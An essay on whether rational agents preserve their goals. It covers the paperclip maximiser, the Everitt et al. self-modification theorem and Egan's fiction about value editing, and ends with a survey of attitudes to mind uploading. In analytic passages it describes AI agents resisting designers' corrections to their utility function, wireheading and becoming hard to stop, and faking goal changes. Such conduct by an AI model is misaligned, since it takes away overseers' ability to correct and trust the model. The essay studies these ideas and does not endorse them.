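Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make 100 clips if it keeps its goal. If it came to want staples instead, it would make only 10 clips, as a by-product. Somebody offers it 50 clips to change. Accepting would bring the total to 60, so it refuses. An offer of 95 would bring the total to 105, so it accepts. If $k$ is the number of clips it expects from keeping the goal, $c$ the number it expects after changing, and $p$ the payment, it changes when

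$$c + p > k,$$

which here means for any payment above 90. It also has to trust the payer. If the 95 clips have only a 90% chance of arriving, the expected total is $10 + 85.5 = 95.5$, and it should refuse. It can't plan to chase the debt later, because by then it will care only about staples.

The agent that accepts 95 clips and the one that refuses 50 both predict their later behaviour, count the resulting paperclips and act on the count. For the agent that accepts, the only premise that fails is that the change would make things worse by its present goals. Agents therefore preserve their goals by default but not in every case, which is why Arbital's title includes the words "by default".

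Charlie might accept an offer too. A commenter on erratio's post pointed out that Charlie may care not only about avoiding delusion but also about his family, who suffer from his depression. Another commenter imagined a trade between Alex, who has a talent for painting but wants the world to have more good music, and Beth, who has a talent for composing but wants more good paintings. If they swap goals, Alex will paint and Beth will compose, which will serve each person's original goal better than keeping it would have.

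Omohundro himself mentions three exceptions. An agent could have a peculiar goal about its own utility function, such as having that function equal zero for as long as possible. An agent could also delete part of a very large utility function to save storage, if it never expected to need that part. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, concerns threats. Suppose a thief plans to take 40 of an agent's 100 clips, and the agent would lose another 20 by retaliating. A pure paperclip maximiser wouldn't retaliate, and the thief knows it. But if the agent gives itself a desire for revenge and lets the thief see this, the thief stays away and the agent keeps all 100.

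Bostrom has a similar list. He adds that other agents may care about what an agent's goals are, and that an agent may want to have certain goals, such as compassion. He also says that agents able to change their goals openly could enforce deals by adopting a terminal goal of keeping their promises. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), also by Omohundro, suggests that criminal systems might accept "law-abiding terms" in their utility functions to avoid being locked up.

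These exceptions might be common among agents that deal with one another. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) open a paper with a story about a paperclip maximiser that changes its utility function to get more paperclips. Among other things, it makes giving in to blackmail enormously unpleasant for itself and convinces potential blackmailers that it has made this change. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. The paper argues that AIs in highly competitive environments might end up with nearly the same utility function, whichever they started with.

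The story illustrates the conclusion, but the game theory has to support it. It does so only if other agents can tell a real change of goals from a faked one. If they can't, an agent does better by keeping its goal and pretending to have changed it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what agents would tend to choose if their desires were picked at random. He found a bias towards choices that preserve their desires, which agrees with Bostrom's conjecture. This bias is compatible with all the exceptions above, and it doesn't show how often real agents would encounter them.

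### What the 2016 theorem requires

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) put the argument into mathematics in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, an agent acts, receives an observation and acts again. Each action also sets the agent's utility function, or its policy for choosing actions, for the next step. The agent can therefore change itself in any way at any time, which deliberately exaggerates what a real agent could do.

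They compare three ways in which an agent might calculate the value $Q$ of an action at time $t$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}\Big]\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}\Big]\\
Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}\Big]
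\end{aligned}
$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility function the agent has now, and $u_{k+1}$ is the one it will have after its action at time $k$. Each utility function gives a score from 0 to 1 at each step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes expected value. The label "re" means the agent accounts for how a modification would change its later actions, and "ig" means it ignores this.

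A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by the goals it will have then. Everitt and colleagues imagine one that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. It finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its own utility to 1, the maximum, whatever happens. It calculates that this is the best choice, because scoring 1 at every future step gives the highest possible total, $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, that total is 10. The agent then has no reason to play chess, and at worst it cares only about surviving to keep receiving the maximum score, which could make it hard to stop.

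An *ignorant* agent judges by its present goals but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now. If the paperclip maximiser reasoned this way, it would expect 100 clips whether or not it switched to staples, so it would be indifferent to the switch. An ignorant agent might also damage itself by accident, like a robot that doesn't realise it is cutting its own circuits.

A *realistic* agent foresees how the change would affect its actions and still judges the result by its present goals. It refuses the change because it would end up with 10 clips instead of 100. A realistic chess agent does not use the command, because its future self would get the maximum score for any move and so would play worse chess.

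The main theorem shows that if a realistic agent chooses optimally at the start, then however it modifies itself, its later actions will be as good, by its original utility function, as those it would have chosen without modification. The proof starts with an agent that is acting optimally now. If a possible successor would act worse after some observation that might occur, choosing that successor has a lower expected value than staying the same, so the agent doesn't choose it. The same reasoning applies to each later step. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, if the new version behaves as well.

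Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent would not modify its utility function, but he assumed that it would modify itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption and showed that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes, however the agent breaks ties between equally good options, whereas Hibbard had shown only that a safe optimal policy exists.

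The theorem is consistent with the example of the agent that sold its goal for 95 clips, because Everitt and colleagues assume that what an agent observes can't depend on how it has modified itself. This rules out cases where others respond to the agent's goals, such as a customer who pays on seeing that the goal has changed, or a thief who stays away on seeing a new desire for revenge. They also assume that utility functions don't refer to modifications, which excludes an agent that wants to become compassionate.

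"Harmless" also has a narrow meaning here, because performance is measured by the original utility function. If the designers got that function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may stop exploring its surroundings if exploring lowers its expected score. It won't rewrite its own utility function, but the theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the chess program to receive rewards for games it hasn't won.

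Omohundro thought that this kind of tampering depended on how designers phrase the goal. A chess robot whose goal is to maximize the number in its win counter will raise the number directly, while one whose goal is to win actual games has no reason to alter the counter.

### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

A person with moral beliefs naturally judges the future by their present goals. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* includes the intuition that a pill could change someone's moral opinions without changing which actions are right. Gandhi can refuse the murder pill on these grounds alone. But Omohundro and Bostrom want an argument that works for any goal, including making paperclips, so they can't assume that the agent believes its goal is right.

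Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that the case for keeping goals fails without that assumption. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). The argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality, which they think permits an agent to give up a goal.

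One of their examples, slightly simplified, is about Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all through the first day but doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. According to the paper, she never fails to take the required means to a goal she has at the time, because she does the painting her goal requires on the first day and no longer has that goal on the second.

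The obvious reply is that Marian made her mistake on the first day, when she wanted a blue wall and knew that it depended on the button, but left the button alone. Southan, Ward and Semler answer that throwing away something one will need is normally irrational, but that a goal is a special case. By the time Marian fails to paint the wall, a blue wall is no longer her goal, so they don't count the unpainted wall as her failure.

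A critic of the paper made the stronger argument in this exchange. People are means-irrational when they don't take the necessary means to their goal, and Marian fails to take a necessary means while she still has the goal. If she had thrown her only brush into a river on the first evening, everyone would agree that she had acted against her own aim. Letting the aim lapse leaves the wall just as unpainted. The two cases differ only if she wanted never to fail at a goal she still has, and most people in her position would instead want the wall to be blue.

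The timing problem does apply to some goals. An agent that wants to make paperclips only for as long as it wants to make them loses nothing by ceasing to want them. An agent that cares only about the clips it makes in the next minute loses nothing if its goal changes after that. If two actions would each produce 10 clips in that minute, and one would also make the agent want cakes afterwards, it has no reason to prefer either action.

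Southan has said that the paper doesn't predict that AIs will abandon their goals, and that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. So a machine that always takes the action that scores highest by its present goals will usually keep those goals, whether or not abandoning them would be irrational. The timing problem is a stronger objection to the claim that every rational agent, however it is built, must behave like that machine.

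### Education and parenthood

People go to university, move abroad and have children, knowing that these things will change what they care about. If agents protect their goals, it seems strange that so many humans make these choices.

Bostrom discusses parenthood. Someone deciding to have a child may not particularly value the future child, or even like children, but may predict that they will come to love this one for its own sake. The parent's values change, which is different from discovering what one valued all along, as when a law student realises that she cares more about fairness than about winning.

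He suggests that the parent may already want to become someone who cares about another person for that person's sake, or may want the experience and social role of being a parent and accept the change of goals as part of it. He also suggests that when a person's goals conflict, they may change one to suit another, as a character in Egan's story "Axiomatic" does. In each case the change serves something the person already wants, as with the 95 clips.

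These explanations are plausible, but one can always suppose that a change in a person served some deeper goal, and then no human behaviour could count against the argument. The deeper goal needs independent evidence. One could ask prospective parents whether they would take a pill that let them do everything a good parent does without ever loving the child. Those who wanted only the role should be willing, while those who wanted to become loving parents should refuse.

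There are also simpler explanations: a couple may badly misjudge how much a baby will change them, or predict the change correctly but not weigh it against what they want now. In either case they don't meet the argument's conditions, so their choice is not evidence against it. Their choice is evidence that intelligent beings can fail to meet those conditions, which matters for enhanced and uploaded people. Bostrom expects that an upload might inherit the motives of the person scanned, though uploading or later enhancement could corrupt them. An upload that did inherit human motives might be as relaxed as people are about letting them drift.

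### Agents without settled goals

The argument also assumes that the agent has present goals definite enough to decide by. Omohundro describes an agent without such goals, which prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up time and fuel.

He expects such agents to become consistent because competitors can exploit inconsistency, and because an AI examining its own code would try to remove even weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet. He bases this on a theorem from economics that an agent that can't be exploited must act as if it were maximising some utility function. Bostrom is more cautious about the related case of an agent with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities. Such an agent can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it doesn't expect to meet one, or never bets, it may have little reason to fix its beliefs.

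Even strong pressure towards consistency doesn't determine which goals will result. Omohundro's traveller could become consistent by reversing any one of its three preferences. Depending on which it reversed, its favourite city would be Memphis, New York or Chicago, and its present preferences can't rank those results because they are circular. Once it has settled on Memphis, it has a reason to protect that preference, but the argument gives us no way to predict beforehand which preference it will protect.

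An agent designed to learn its goals raises a similar problem. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning works by changing the utility function, a realistic agent will want to stop learning, because it judges any new utility function by its current one. An agent with the fixed goal of giving people what they want, whatever that turns out to be, would not have this reason to stop, because learning would change its beliefs about how to achieve the goal but not the goal itself.

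### Wanting to keep a goal and being able to

Gandhi knows what the murder pill does, but an agent that modifies itself may not know what a change will do. Arbital distinguishes wanting stable goals from having the skill to keep them. An agent that understands how its code affects the world will want stable goals, but it may not know which changes to its code would preserve them. It might then refuse to modify itself at all, or change its goals by mistake.

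Small errors add up. If each modification has a 99% chance of leaving the goal intact, and the errors are independent, the chance that the original goal survives 100 modifications is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Wanting to keep its goals won't help an agent restore them once they have changed. An agent whose goal has accidentally changed from making paperclips to making staples will judge the future by how many staples it contains, and will defend the new goal as firmly as it would have defended the old one. Omohundro therefore expects self-improving systems to study themselves in detail before changing anything. This makes an error less likely, but it may not reduce the risk enough.

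Contributors to a mailing list were already arguing about this in *Re: supergoal stability* (2002). One compared the arguments for stable goals to old arguments that the weather was stable, which people took seriously until they learned about chaos. He suspected that nobody could really study goal systems until there were AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Another asked whether a complex dynamical system was the right comparison for an intelligent being. The question is fair because an intelligent being, unlike a storm, can try to stay on course. But trying helps only if the agent can detect that it has drifted, and the argument from Gandhi's pill gives no reason to think it can.

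An agent that builds another agent faces the same difficulty as one that rewrites itself, and Arbital's argument covers both cases. AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors.

Even an agent that understands every change perfectly can lose its goals if it considers the changes one at a time. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him 1% more murderous. Suppose that at each stage Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5% more murderous than he is then, but no more. He takes five pills, intending to stop there. But the slightly more murderous Gandhi is comfortable with a further 5%, so he takes five more, and so on until he is killing everyone he meets.

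Each of these Gandhis judges the next step correctly by the goals he has at the time. The original Gandhi's mistake was to predict only how the 95% Gandhi would treat other people, and not whether he would take more pills. If he sees that the first five pills will lead to more, he will refuse them all, unless he can bind himself to stop. Alexander suggests choosing an arbitrary stopping point in advance and treating it as a fence, though it must still restrain a Gandhi who is slightly less opposed to murder than the one who chose it.

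## Stories of people who edit their own values

Most characters in Greg Egan's fiction who alter what they want do it because they would rather be different, whereas Gandhi takes his pills for the money. Egan also explains in some detail how the alteration works, so his stories can serve as counterexamples to general claims about how values change, much as Carlisle Cullen did to Williams's claim that immortality would be boring. But the strength of a counterexample depends on the mechanism behind it, so we have to keep track of what Egan simply stipulated.

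### Three days without a conscience

In "Axiomatic" (1990), Mark Carver wants revenge on the man who killed his wife, Amy, but he believes killing is wrong. Shops sell implants that wire a belief into the buyer's brain for anywhere from an hour to forever. A Strange Horizons review of the collection containing the story quotes some of the beliefs on offer, including "I am happy in my job" and "There is life after death". Carver buys the belief that people are meat and sets it to last three days. He kills the murderer. He also stops grieving, because he now believes Amy was meat too. When the implant switches off, his old convictions return, but he remembers how peaceful he felt and wants that peace "for the rest of my life", so he prepares to install the belief permanently.

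The story counts against the claim that a temporary change of values can do no lasting harm. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people for three days, and he will spend those days alone in a locked cell. Nobody will die, so the offer looks harmless by his present goals, and he might accept it in return for a large enough donation to the poor. But he should also ask what he will remember afterwards. Although Carver knew what he would do while the implant was running, he didn't foresee what he would want after it stopped.

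Egan stipulated that the implant leaves memories alone and that despising human life feels peaceful. If the three days had been frightening, or if Carver had forgotten them, he would probably have gone home with his old values. Peace also attracted him more than it would attract most people, because he had been in pain for five years. Egan gives a better reason for Carver's contempt extending to Amy. Ellis explains in the 2007 essay *Recovered Writing* that the implants imitate neural structures found in real people's brains and don't encode a sentence. The buyer therefore gets a whole attitude and can't exempt his wife from it. People who try a drug once and keep craving it are better evidence than Carver that a temporary state can leave a lasting desire.

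Ellis interprets Carver using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account of what makes someone a person. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat or take revenge. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. If someone also wants that desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he thinks only beings with second-order volitions are persons. His example of a second-order desire without a second-order volition is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug, to understand them, without wanting to take it.

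Ellis thinks Carver has a second-order volition to kill, which the implant lets him carry out. That fits his buying the implant, but not what he had told himself for years, that he would never go through with it. His later decision to make the belief permanent is harder to classify. He wants to want what he wanted during the three days. He also finds the prospect repugnant, but dismisses the repugnance because it won't last. On Frankfurt's account, he is taking sides in a conflict between his own desires, as persons do. But one of those desires exists only because of the implant, so his endorsement of the new value is little evidence of whether he would have endorsed it when he bought the implant.

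### Loyal to what?

Carver chose his implant, but Nick, the private investigator in Egan's *Quarantine* (1992), has one forced on him. He already has many commercial modifications, or "mods", when the novel begins. A mod that decodes confidential phone calls inside the user's brain costs $5,999. When Nick breaks into a research company, its guards catch him and install a mod that makes him loyal to an alliance called the Ensemble. He wakes up not knowing what the Ensemble does but convinced that nothing in his life matters more.

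Nick knows that his enemies gave him his values. He still thinks that tampering with people's brains is abhorrent as a rule, and he can describe how his old self would have tried to escape, but he doesn't want to get rid of those values. The argument from Gandhi's pill predicts this, since it applies to an imposed goal as much as to one held since childhood.

The novel also bears on the claim that an agent with an unalterable goal will behave predictably. The mod makes Nick's loyalty physically permanent, but a scientist called Lui, who has the same mod, persuades him that it doesn't require obedience:

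1. The mod makes people loyal to the Ensemble, not to whoever happens to be running it.
2. Managers without the mod may put their own interests first.
3. So only people with the mod can be trusted to judge what the true Ensemble is.
4. Nothing in the mod defines the Ensemble, so whatever they sincerely take it to be is what they are loyal to.

Nick joins a secret group of people who reason this way. They agree that the existing organisation is a sham, but each has a different idea of what the real one is. The managers have lost control of the people they thought they had secured, although no neuron in the mod has changed.

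This is possible because Egan stipulates two things about the mod. First, it leaves its victim's reason and memory intact because, Egan explains, hiding the mod from him would take so much censorship that he would be left close to an idiot. Second, it makes him loyal to an idea without fixing what the idea refers to. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about self-modifying agents doesn't cover such a case, because their agents' utility functions leave nothing to interpret. A manufacturer who had wired in obedience to one named manager might have had less trouble from Nick, though Nick could still have argued about what she would really have wanted.

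Lui's last step is doubtful. "The Ensemble" ordinarily means the alliance Nick's captors told him about, and a truly loyal man ought to be suspicious of an argument that frees him from its orders. Nick partly sees this, since he finds the reasoning insane when he is alone and needs the others' company to keep believing it. But people have often quarrelled over what a shared loyalty demands. Nick compares his group to the Reformation, in which Christians who agreed on the authority of scripture fought over what it required, and that history is much better evidence than the novel that such disagreements can happen.

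In another passage, quoted in Strange Horizons' review of the novel, Egan makes the case for mods that people choose, asking whether they are so terrible merely "because they actually let people get what they want". This is a fair defence of the mods Nick used to suppress his grief for his wife, Karen. But the loyalty mod, once installed, passes the same test, since Nick now wants to serve the Ensemble and gets to do so. Anyone using this defence therefore needs to specify whether the person must have wanted the result before the mod was installed.

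### Choosing what to enjoy

When he is twelve, Mark, the narrator of *Reasons To Be Cheerful* (Egan 1997), has a brain tumour that floods him with the chemical his brain uses to signal happiness. The treatment kills the tumour but also every neuron that responds to the chemical, and for eighteen years nothing gives him pleasure.

Surgeons then fill the dead regions with an artificial network that combines the wiring of 4,000 dead men, so that wherever any of them had a connection, Mark has one too. The designers expect his surviving memories to prune the network until it fits him. After a few days the pruning stops, and he loves everything. He gives no piece of music less than 18 out of 20, every meal is delicious, and every face is beautiful. His doctors offer to switch the network off or give him controls. He chooses the controls, imaginary sliders that he can move to set how much pleasure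 each kind of thing gives him.

Mark starts with his sliders near the top and then moves them down, though many people suspect that anyone with such sliders would push them all to the top. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic chess program does the equivalent. Mark is glad that he can enjoy Beethoven, but he thinks a joy that anything can produce isn't really his. He gives up pleasure for the sake of something else, which shows that a person with full control over his pleasures needn't care only about pleasure.

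Mark relies on old wants throughout the story, so it is not a counterexample to a second claim, that nobody can choose what to want without already wanting something. He makes himself crave fruit to avoid dying of a heart attack at 55. He decides to be happy with a lean body because his software shows that he could have one. He checks his new pleasures against two rules, that he isn't deceiving himself and isn't hurting anyone, which he says he took from his childhood self. Even before the operation he wanted a job, a family and "ordinary love".

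He gets stuck where these wants give no answer. The network has made him equally attracted to men and women. He would like to settle on one, partly because he wants to be monogamous, but even brain scans and the latest genetic research can't tell him which he would otherwise have been attracted to. Removing either attraction feels like mutilation. He could ask which would make life easier, but then he wonders whose life he would be living. The story therefore supports the claim it seemed to refute, or at least gives no example of a choice made without relying on existing wants.

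Mark's trouble also illustrates a standard objection to Frankfurt. For Frankfurt, a person has freedom of the will if they are free to have the will they want, and Mark has this freedom almost literally. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are just more desires, and that being about other desires doesn't give them any special authority. Mark can satisfy a second-order desire in a few seconds, but he often has no reason to have one rather than another.

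When he wants to fall in love, he turns his interest in people down to 3 or 4, waits in the bookshop where he works, and slowly turns it up again while a customer called Julia is browsing. The higher the setting, the more he wants to raise it, but he stops at a limit he fixed in advance, like Alexander's fence for Gandhi. He has also promised himself that he will only notice her, but he breaks that promise when she reaches the counter and he asks her out for coffee. They become lovers. When he tells her how he came to choose her, she leaves him. He could end the pain at once, but he decides to let it run its course.

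Mark is much safer than Carver because Egan stipulates that the sliders change what pleases Mark but leave his memory and judgement alone, and that he can reverse any setting. If the sliders had also changed what he thought was worth wanting, each adjustment would have altered the standards he used for the next, and he might have become someone he would have hated at twelve.

### One passion after another

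Peer, one of the Copies in *Permutation City*, uses similar powers with far fewer scruples. When Egan introduces him, he is climbing down a skyscraper that has no top or bottom, in pure joy. He has removed his need for food, sleep, sex, company and a change of scenery, and supervisory software called an exoself stops those needs from returning. He seems to remember climbing for ever, though only seven minutes have passed. Over the next seven thousand years he becomes absorbed in one occupation after another, including mathematics, writing librettos and carpentry. While he is absorbed in carpentry, his companion Kate takes him to a meeting about first contact with an alien species, and he complains that he could have been making table legs.

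Peer is a stronger counterexample than the vampire Carlisle to Williams's claim that an immortal would get bored, because Egan describes how Peer stays content. But Williams also required that an immortal's later life make sense in light of his present aims. A mathematician who learns that he will one day care only about table legs may see little reason to want that future, however much he will enjoy it as a carpenter.

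Peer also seems to contradict the claim that agents defend their terminal goals. If making table legs were his terminal goal, he should stop his software from giving him a different passion, such as writing librettos, because he would then make very few table legs. But he lets the changes happen. He may not reason as the argument assumes, but a simpler explanation is that table legs were never his terminal goal. He wants to be happy about something, and it doesn't matter what. He himself calls his reasons for being happy "arbitrary". On this reading, his terminal goal has been stable for millennia.

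That stability would be little comfort to his friends. At the end of the novel, Peer decides that he is already "an endless series of people", and that they need not exist one at a time. He proposes to turn himself into a thousand or a million happy strangers who can keep Kate company. She tells him that this would just be dying. Farnell likewise suggests that Peer may cross the line between transforming himself and death. If all he wants is for somebody to be happy, he has no reason to be one of the happy people. An agent can keep a goal and still conclude that achieving it doesn't require him to exist, a possibility that an argument based only on whether goals persist will miss.

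Kate says she couldn't live this way. Egan stipulated that a person can acquire a complete passion with no history behind it, and that having chosen the passion doesn't spoil it. Mark could stop loving Julia by moving a few sliders, and his doubts about her suggest that, for many people, having chosen a passion would spoil it.

### Outlooks that nobody gives up

Peer can always open a menu and change again, but some changes in *Diaspora* (1997) remove that option. The citizens of its computer-based societies can run "outlooks", packages of values and tastes that alter how their minds work. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, recommending the novel in Five Books' *Books by Greg Egan*, says that people who can adopt and later drop a worldview, and who don't need to earn a living, face the existentialists' question in its purest form.

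People can give up most outlooks, but in *Re: Heuristics and Identity* (1998), Hal Finney, a contributor to a mailing list, described some that reinforce themselves, so that people who adopt one never want to give it up. People can't count on trying such an outlook and dropping it if it turns out badly, because once they hold it, they won't think it has turned out badly.

Like small errors in self-modification, a small risk of this kind adds up over a long life. Suppose 1% of outlooks are traps, and a citizen picks 500 of them at random, one after another. The chance of getting through all 500 without being caught is

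$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007,$$

or less than 1%. If a test catches nine traps in ten, the risk per outlook falls to about 0.1%, and the chance of staying free rises to about 61%. These figures are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. In a population that experiments freely, people leave the ordinary outlooks and don't leave the traps, so the traps gain adherents whether or not there is anything good about them. An observer who saw that most of the oldest citizens held the same few outlooks couldn't conclude that these were the wisest.

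Egan's characters can test an outlook before adopting it. According to Finney, their minds are similar enough in structure for them to simulate its effects crudely, which reveals most dangers. The simulation has to be crude because, as the person Finney was answering had pointed out, a completely accurate simulation of a mind with new ways of thinking would itself be a new intelligent being, and if the outlook were a trap, that being would be caught in it. Egan therefore assumes that a simulation can be detailed enough to detect a trap without creating such a being. No one knows whether this is possible for real minds.

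The test wouldn't protect somebody who wants to be trapped. Early in the novel, Inoshiro persuades a cautious friend, Yatima, to run a temporary outlook to appreciate a work of art. Yatima reports feeling modified but still the same person, and Inoshiro says "pity". Later the two fail to save most of Earth's remaining biological humans from a burst of gamma rays. Inoshiro can't bear what happened and adopts an outlook in which striving is futile and any later change of mind is impossible.

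Ellis argues that Inoshiro thereby loses freedom of the will and becomes less than a full person, and that friends might regard the act as suicide. But Frankfurt himself describes a willing addict, who couldn't resist the drug if he tried but is delighted with his addiction and would renew it if it faded. Frankfurt says this man's will isn't free, but he still takes the drug of his own free will. Nick and the altered Inoshiro seem to be in the same position. If so, we can't object that they act against their will, and must instead explain what is wrong with the will they have.

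### Whose standards should count?

Yatima thinks the altered Inoshiro is no longer Inoshiro, while the altered Inoshiro has no complaints. To decide whether the change was a mistake, we need to know whether to judge it by Inoshiro's old values or the new ones.

Parfit's young Russian nobleman, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), wants his earlier values to prevail. He signs a document that will automatically give his land to the peasants when he inherits it, and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to release him.

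His wife may reasonably feel that she can't, because she made the promise to the young man and only he could release her from it. The earlier self also has a more general claim, since someone deciding whether to change has only their earlier values to decide with. If we let the later values settle the matter, any change that makes people approve of it will count as an improvement. That would include Nick's loyalty, which he approves of, and the pill that makes Gandhi murderous, which he would be glad he took.

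But the older Russian is the one who will have to live without the land, and he may have learned something about estates, peasants or himself. If earlier selves had the right to bind later ones, people could be governed for life by the first values they felt strongly about, which few would want. A fifteen-year-old's musical tastes, politics and choice of husband could bind the same person at fifty, and depressed Charlie could refuse his cure permanently.

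The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a further difficulty for the earlier self in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach a person something they could not have learned any other way, and some also change what the person cares about. Paul's example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they say it is wonderful and no human can understand why. You can't work out how good it would be for you, because you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and by then you will be judging it as a vampire. She thinks having a first child is a real choice of this kind. She suggests we stop trying to estimate how much we would enjoy the new life and ask instead whether we want to discover who we would become.

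The vampires' testimony is evidence only if they would have said something different had the life been bad. A trial period doesn't clearly help either. Carver had one and learned exactly what it was like to think that people are meat, but the trial also changed the values he used to judge it.

Suppose that a man rates a life without children at 8 out of 10 and a life as a father at 5, and that if he became a father, he would rate that life at 9:

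| | Rating by the man now | Rating by the man who would be living that life |
|---|---|---|
| No child | 8 | 8 |
| Child | 5 | 9 |

By his present values he should stay childless, and by the values he would have in each life he should become a father. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that a decision should give some weight to the values of one's past, present and future selves. If the man gives his present rating a weight of $w$ and the later rating the rest, fatherhood scores

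$$5w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 4w,$$

which beats 8 only if $w$ is below one quarter. This shows clearly what the two sides disagree about, but it doesn't tell him which weight to use. It also assumes that a father's 9 means more satisfaction than a childless man's 8, when his standards may simply have shifted. And with a weight near zero, the rule would recommend any pill that makes people rate their lives at 10.

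Neither self should prevail merely because it came earlier or later. It seems better to ask how the later values came about, and whether the later self would have disapproved of a bad change. Nick would praise the Ensemble whether it was curing diseases or spreading them, so his praise has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gives his earlier self no reason to change his mind. The older Russian's new opinion rests on a reason the young man could also have recognised if he has watched a neighbour give away his land and ruin the village, but not if he has merely grown fond of good wine. The same test applies to the earlier self. Charlie would refuse his cure however well it worked, so his refusal isn't evidence against it.

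It can also help to look for standards that both selves accept. Mark held his two rules before the virus and still holds them after the operation. Nick still believes that nobody should rewire other people's brains without their consent, but he makes an exception for the Ensemble. We could ask him whether a rival organisation with equally important work would have been entitled to do the same to him. If he says no, and can't name any difference except that it isn't the Ensemble, then his captors wronged him by a standard he has held all along. He may agree and go on serving them anyway. Someone like Inoshiro, whose new outlook replaces beliefs about the self and about whether anything is worth doing, may share no standard with the earlier self, and then their disagreement may have no solution.

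### Conceivable and likely

Egan's stories are useful because they raise cases that are easy to overlook, though a critic of the argument from Gandhi's pill could have thought of all of them without Egan. Someone trying to protect an agent's values might concentrate on stopping unwelcome changes and forget to ask what the agent will remember of a temporary one, how it might reinterpret a goal that nobody can alter, or whether trying out a value will make it impossible to give up.

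These stories don't show how often any of this would happen. They also aren't five separate pieces of evidence, because one author wrote them all and they share a large assumption, that a device could change a single value or pleasure and leave the rest of the mind working normally. If real values are too entangled with memory and habit for that, all five stories fail as evidence. The Strange Horizons review of "Axiomatic" said that science had only fuzzy notions of how beliefs form and none of how to change them by physically changing the brain.

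Good-story bias also affects which cases writers choose. Most people who rented a belief for three days might find it mildly interesting, let it lapse and forget it, but magazines would be unlikely to publish a story about that.

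## How science fiction is linked to readers' opinions

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants in all. In each study, the people most interested in science fiction approved of uploading more. It is much less clear why, and one might expect people who enjoy stories like Egan's to be wary of uploading, since few of his characters come out of their alterations well.

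### The scientist who wakes up in a computer

Participants read a short story adapted from Moravec's operation. A scientist injects himself with tiny machines that enter his brain, replace his neurons one at a time and copy each neuron's function to a computer. When the machines have finished, his body falls limp to the floor and he wakes up inside the computer.

Participants then rated statements such as "There was nothing wrong with the scientist's actions" from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the answers into one score. Before the story, participants had filled in a 12-item scale of interest in science fiction, also from 1 to 7. Some items asked whether participants consumed a lot of science fiction and others whether they found the subject interesting, so the scale mixes how much science fiction people read or watch with how much they like it.

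The researchers used multiple regression, which estimates how approval changes with one trait among people who are alike on the other traits in the model. The table gives the results from each study's final model. (The pilot measured disapproval, so its signs are reversed here.)

| Study | Participants | Change in approval per extra point of interest in science fiction (95% interval) | Change per extra point on the purity scale |
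|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 268 Americans, online | +0.10 (0.03 to 0.18) | −0.25 |
| 1 | 160 visitors to a Finnish library | +0.24 (0.11 to 0.38) | −0.23 |
| 2 | 221 visitors to the same library | +0.29 (0.16 to 0.42) | −0.27 |
| 3 | 303 Finnish students, online | +0.21 (0.10 to 0.33) | −0.14 |

A two-point difference in interest in science fiction was associated with a difference in approval of about half a point among Finns and a fifth of a point among Americans. The paper calls interest in science fiction a strong predictor, which overstates the American result. All the traits in a final model together accounted for 9% to 32% of the variation in approval.

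### Purity, disgust and death

The purity scale measures how much people care about standards of decency and sanctity, with items such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". People with high scores condemned the scientist more in all four studies. People who said they were easily disgusted by sexual things, such as overhearing strangers having sex, also condemned the scientist more in Studies 2 and 3. Neither disgust at germs and dirt nor disgust at wrongdoing such as shoplifting made a significant difference.

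Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that a biological component might be involved. They connect their results with Leon Kass, who opposed such technologies partly because they repelled him, and called this the wisdom of repugnance. Few participants seem to have felt much repugnance, since their average answer was below 3 out of 7 when the researchers asked how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were. The results therefore don't establish what a critic of Kass might conclude, that the repugnance comes from the person and is not evidence about uploading. The link is between two sets of questionnaire answers, and it doesn't show where the disgust comes from or whether it is wise.

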